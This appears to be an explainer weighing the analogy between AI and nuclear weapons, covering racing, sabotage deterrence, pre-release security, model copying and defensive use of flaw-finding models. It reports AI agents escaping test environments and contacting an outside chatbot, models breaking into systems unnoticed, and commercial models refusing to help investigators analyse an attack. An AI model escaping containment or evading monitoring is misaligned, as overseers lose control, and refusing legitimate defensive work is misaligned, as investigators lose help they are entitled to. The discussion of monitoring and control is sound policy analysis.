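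If others will have a dangerous capability within months anyway, one company's decision not to develop it would remove little of the danger. But followers may be that close partly because the leading companies keep moving ahead. They can copy the leaders' published methods, train on the leaders' models' answers, and raise money by promising to catch up. This would be the AI version of the Canberra claim that arsenals lead other states to build their own. If the leaders stopped, the followers might slow down too, but nobody has shown by how much.

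In July, wider access to AI models helped Hugging Face investigate an attack on its systems. Leading commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their filters could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days.

### Racing and sabotage

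Competition may make both accidents and theft more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a state as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. It defines AGI as a system at least as able as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing believe that whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else.

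The two philosophers present the supporters' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Two states each choose whether to race, and points show only how the outcomes rank for each state. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

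They reject this picture partly because racing is dangerous for the winner too. Suppose the added risk of disaster lowers the value of racing by 1.5 points. A state that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. If the other state races, the first still does slightly better by racing too, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do so, which makes inspection and reassurance very valuable. The dispute about racing is therefore largely about how dangerous the participants think AGI is, since a government that thinks the danger is small will still see a prisoner's dilemma.

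A state that fears losing the race can also attack the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that rushes to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have reason to stop the project first, perhaps by secretly corrupting the model's training or, in the last resort, by bombing the data centre. If every state expects this response, none will make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this standoff.

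Under MAIM, states threaten a rival over what they think it will soon be able to do, whereas under mutual assured destruction they threaten to retaliate if it uses its weapons. Israel similarly attacked reactors in Iraq and Syria that had never produced a bomb. A government that wanted superintelligence only to cure diseases would face the same threat, because its rivals could not rely on its good intentions or those of its successors.

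Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a more direct link to nuclear war. Advanced AI might be able to locate submarines at sea or missile launchers hidden on land. A state that relies on them to retaliate would then fear a disarming attack, which can make both sides more willing to strike first. This could happen even if the capability did not exist, as long as a government believed it did. This is probably the clearest way an AI capability that nobody meant to use could lead to a global catastrophe. No public evidence shows that any AI system can yet find submarines reliably.

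Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as a way to keep the peace, and recommend that governments agree in advance on steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. Critics doubt that it would be stable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that nobody knows which step in AI development should set off an attack, and that sabotage might delay a project without ending it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that a state might not see how close its rival was, and so could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that nuclear deterrence also works without perfect information. It does, but it has to prevent a missile launch, which sensors can detect within minutes, whereas the progress of a training run is much harder to see from outside.

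Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main dangers of an AI race, although they accept that carefully designed deterrence might help to avoid such a race. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI rivalry to Schelling's picture of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol, where either might start a fire by mistake.

An episode in November 2026 suggests how officials might come to mistake an ordinary failure for an AI attack. Disruptions hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American air traffic authority. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology business thought superintelligence could be responsible, though he added that he was 98 per cent certain the disruptions were not cyberattacks. Investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation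 and a software bug, and IBTimes UK reports no evidence of a connection with AI. Once people know that AI systems can break into real networks, they may suspect an attack whenever a failure is unexplained. In a crisis with China, a less cautious official might have acted on that suspicion before investigators found the cause.

### Security before release

Companies have partly accepted that the danger begins before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, adopted in April 2025, requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with High capability in a field such as cyberattack. A model with Critical capability needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A model has Critical capability in cyberattack if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

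On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level for cyberattack capability. The company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities and began releasing a restricted version two days later. Under OpenAI's own rules, the model therefore needed guarding before any customer had used it.

After the July incident, OpenAI also tied its monitoring to capability. Software must now watch the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. For models of Astra's class, the rule covers all tool use. When the software raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the reverse of launch on warning, because staff pause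 when they are unsure, and a false alarm wastes only some computing time.

The rule may not work as written. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped from its test environment during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If that is accurate, the new safeguards caught the escape quickly but did not stop the training promptly, though the known consequences were trivial.

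Competition also gives developers a reason to loosen such rules. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors. Governments have begun to set some requirements of their own. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI models, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state.

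## The case that AI capabilities are too unlike weapons

Some critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons are researchers who study nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear comparison seems to have become the dominant one. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first, and the American energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

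A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval published in Russian translation, argues that nuclear control has worked less well than those who want to copy it think. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their weapons programmes because of the cost, and South Korea and Taiwan did so under American pressure. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built nuclear weapons anyway.

This objection concerns whether remedies designed for nuclear weapons would work for AI. If inspectors could not stop a determined state from building a bomb, an agency modelled on theirs may fail to control AI, but that would not make AI safer. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many use the comparison as a source of concepts or warnings, and argues that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI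 is useful in itself. A difference between the technologies weakens the claim that AI is dangerous only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, or brings benefits that outweigh the harm.

### Value in use

If existential deterrence works, a warhead can deter attacks while it sits in a bunker. An AI model in encrypted storage gives its owner almost nothing, because it has to be running to write software or help doctors. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI differs fundamentally from nuclear technology because it is general-purpose and useful across the economy. This is a strong argument against treating a capable model like a warhead. A model can be worth keeping for many uses, such as helping to cure diseases, while the case for keeping warheads rests almost entirely on the wars they may prevent.

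The same difference makes accidents more likely. A state can store warheads apart from missiles for decades and lose little, but a company loses money every hour its model is idle. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm on each task and performs a billion tasks a day, it will cause serious harm about once a day.

AI companies also run their models millions of times, so they can study small failures before a large one happens, whereas nobody can practise a nuclear war. But they have to notice the failures, and Anthropic missed some of its models' break-ins for months. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the lessons from one may not apply to the next.

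### Companies and copies

States built nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI models. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, these companies move faster than governments can regulate them. Gibbons compares their heads to the American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone. Releasing a model is not itself an attack, though people may later use the model to harm millions. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison usefully draws attention to how much depends on single individuals.

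Private ownership of AI could make restraint easier. A legislature can require a company on its territory to prove that a model is safe, whereas no outside authority can make Russia dismantle a warhead. Hatz describes one such proposal, borrowed from nuclear power regulation, that would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a nuclear policy podcast, say that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

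However, company and state are already hard to separate. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company had restricted military use of its models. Less than 24 hours later, according to Lawfare, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude as they began operations against Iran. A government that depends on a model in wartime has less reason to make the model's developer slow down.

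The reasoning about nuclear spread applies even more strongly to AI because models can be copied. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count missiles, but people can copy, transfer and adapt a model, as Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* article, points out. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, accepts the comparison for the worst outcomes but notes that AI has far lower barriers to entry and can spread much faster. The Canberra commissioners' remedy of elimination is not available once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer cannot get them back and destroy them as South Africa did with its six bombs.

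Governments might control the chips instead. Hatz describes a study by Mauricio Baker, who concluded from the history of arms control that checking AI agreements could be manageable if inspectors focused on hardware. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Limiting new chips does little to stop people from running a finished model on chips they already own. The limit can still restrict the scale of an attack, because running thousands of agents takes far more hardware than storing the weights.

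### Agents that act

A working warhead does nothing until someone sends it the right signals, whereas an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and may take some that nobody approved. In April 2026 a blog post from the Institute for Security and Technology urged policymakers to view Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at breaking into computers, as a loss-of-control risk instead of concentrating on misuse.

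This difference strengthens the case for danger without intent. Unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon requires a rogue officer or a thief, whereas an agent can carry out an unauthorised attack even if every human involved is loyal. A safety switch is also harder to build for an agent. A warhead's strong links can block nearly every signal because the warhead needs to do only one thing. An agent has to issue thousands of different commands to be useful, and a harmful command may look the same as a harmless one.

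The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the best reply in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, and argue that people can control what a capable system can affect. A company can give the system only the access its task requires, monitor it, and add circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Engineers already protect other computer systems in these ways.

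OpenAI's accident in July 2026 is evidence both for and against this reply, because the agents escaped their isolation but the company had not switched on its monitoring. People can also stop a running agent if they notice it, which they can't do with a ballistic missile after launch.

Rivals may find it difficult to share such safeguards. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and much trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Controls on AI agents are likely to be hard to share for the same reason, since a company can hardly explain how it contains a model without revealing something about how the model works.

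### Harm that takes time

If a nuclear weapon destroyed a city, everyone would know within minutes, but the harm from AI may build up slowly. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, calls it misleading to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and warns that doing so could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous behaviour of the arms race.

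Slow harm gives people time to respond, and they can undo some of it. A company can change stolen passwords and restore a damaged database from a backup. A government that suspects an AI attack usually has hours or days to investigate, while a president who receives warning of incoming missiles has only minutes. This difference weakens the comparison with inadvertent war more than any other.

Slow harm can still be large. The CISAC essay's title compares AI to nuclear winter, and in the simulations described earlier, far more people starve over two years than die in the explosions. Some AI harms are also permanent, such as the release of a contagious pathogen or the theft of secrets. Slow or obscure harm also puts less pressure on governments to act. The *Foreign Affairs* article notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and expresses doubt that test accidents remote from most people's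 lives can sustain political pressure for oversight.

Kluth points out that rivals who face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can settle into a stable pattern, as the superpowers eventually did with deterrence. He thinks AI changes too quickly for this. The superpowers had decades to learn each other's habits, and their weapons changed slowly compared with AI models.

### Finding flaws in order to repair them

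The objectors' most hopeful argument is that people can use the same AI capability to attack and to defend. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner repair it, whereas a hydrogen bomb cannot make a city able to withstand a nuclear attack. Everyone who uses the program can then install the repair, which is as easy to copy as an attack.

Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence* describes the use of AI for both attack and defence. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to spy on roughly thirty targets, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In April 2026 the company revealed that its model Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations, including Amazon,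 Apple and Microsoft, access for defence, according to United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026).

Finding thousands of flaws protects nobody until someone repairs them, and when Anthropic announced Mythos, it said that more than 99 per cent were still unrepaired. But some repairs soon followed. Later in April, Mozilla announced that a new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos had found. A version released in February had fixed 22 flaws found with an older Claude model. Mozilla worked with Anthropic on this, but it had its own reasons to check the reports, since every false one would waste its engineers' time.

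Evidence also comes from outside the big AI companies. In August 2025, automated systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In January 2026, the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, fixed twelve flaws, and the security firm AISLE reported that its AI system had found all twelve.

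These successes involve projects with skilled people ready to act. The maintainers of curl, a small program built into billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of flaws in January 2026 because AI tools had helped people flood them with worthless reports. People can also keep using software with known flaws, as WannaCry showed. In a survey cited in Threat Beat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap*, 75 per cent of respondents said their organisation had knowingly put vulnerable code into service. A published repair can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the repair.

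The defensive argument therefore holds for software that someone maintains and updates, but it is weak for neglected software and weaker still for biology. An AI model that could help someone design a pathogen might also help scientists design a vaccine, but billions of people cannot be vaccinated overnight. Even with the fast work on covid-19, the first vaccinations outside trials came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published.

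Defensive use also makes dangerous capabilities hard to ban. Hatz cites a study of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which argues that future agreements on AI will depend on distinguishing permitted systems from restricted ones. The same model can look for flaws to repair or to exploit, so an inspector would have to judge its owner's purpose.

### Whether a few months' delay is worth having

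If rivals will have the same capability within months, withholding it may seem pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that attempts to stop AI from spreading make everyone depend on a few companies, which concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks, whoever has the models. Hugging Face relied on an open Chinese model to investigate the July attack, which supports their argument.

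The reply is that a delay gives defenders time. How much this helps depends on how fast repairs happen. Suppose that attackers and defenders have equally good models, that each side needs three months on average to find a given flaw, and that the chance of finding it is the same every day. The table shows the chance that attackers find the flaw before its owner has repaired it and users have installed the repair.

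| Time to repair and install | Both sides start together | Defenders start six months early |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 54% | 7% |
| Three months | 82% | 18% |
| One year | 99% | 93% |

These inputs are illustrative, but a six-month head start is within the estimated lag of open models on cyber tasks. If both sides start together, attackers find the flaw first half the time, however fast the repairs are. A head start makes a large difference when repairs take weeks or months, but very little when they take a year.

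If a company never builds a capability, or locks the model away, defenders get no head start and flaws go unrepaired until a rival develops the same capability. Restricted release, as in Project Glasswing, helps, and a company could repeat it with each new model. But it favours large firms over the hospitals and volunteer projects that repair their software most slowly. Melissa Hathaway, whose work Threat Beat summarises, argues that reporting and repairing flaws must become a coordinated national and international effort.

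The head start may also be shorter than it looks, and it disappears if thieves take the model's weights in the first week. Hatz describes a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord. Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the project despite intense secrecy, and Ord concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would stay close behind an AI project and leave it very little time for safety research.

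Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures meant for superintelligent AI would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035 but have asked the wrong question, because AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. Repairing software is worthwhile whichever view is right. The disagreement matters more for a capability whose harm nobody could repair in time. A short delay would then achieve little, and the choice would be between living with the capability and preventing everyone from building it.

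| Danger | Nuclear reasoning applied to AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Holds | Models run constantly and agents can act without orders, so accidents are more frequent, but the known ones have been small and mostly repairable |
| Escalation | Weakens | Governments usually have longer than a few minutes to decide, unless AI seems to threaten their nuclear forces |
| Spread | Strengthens | People can copy a model and cannot recall it, and rivals catch up within months |
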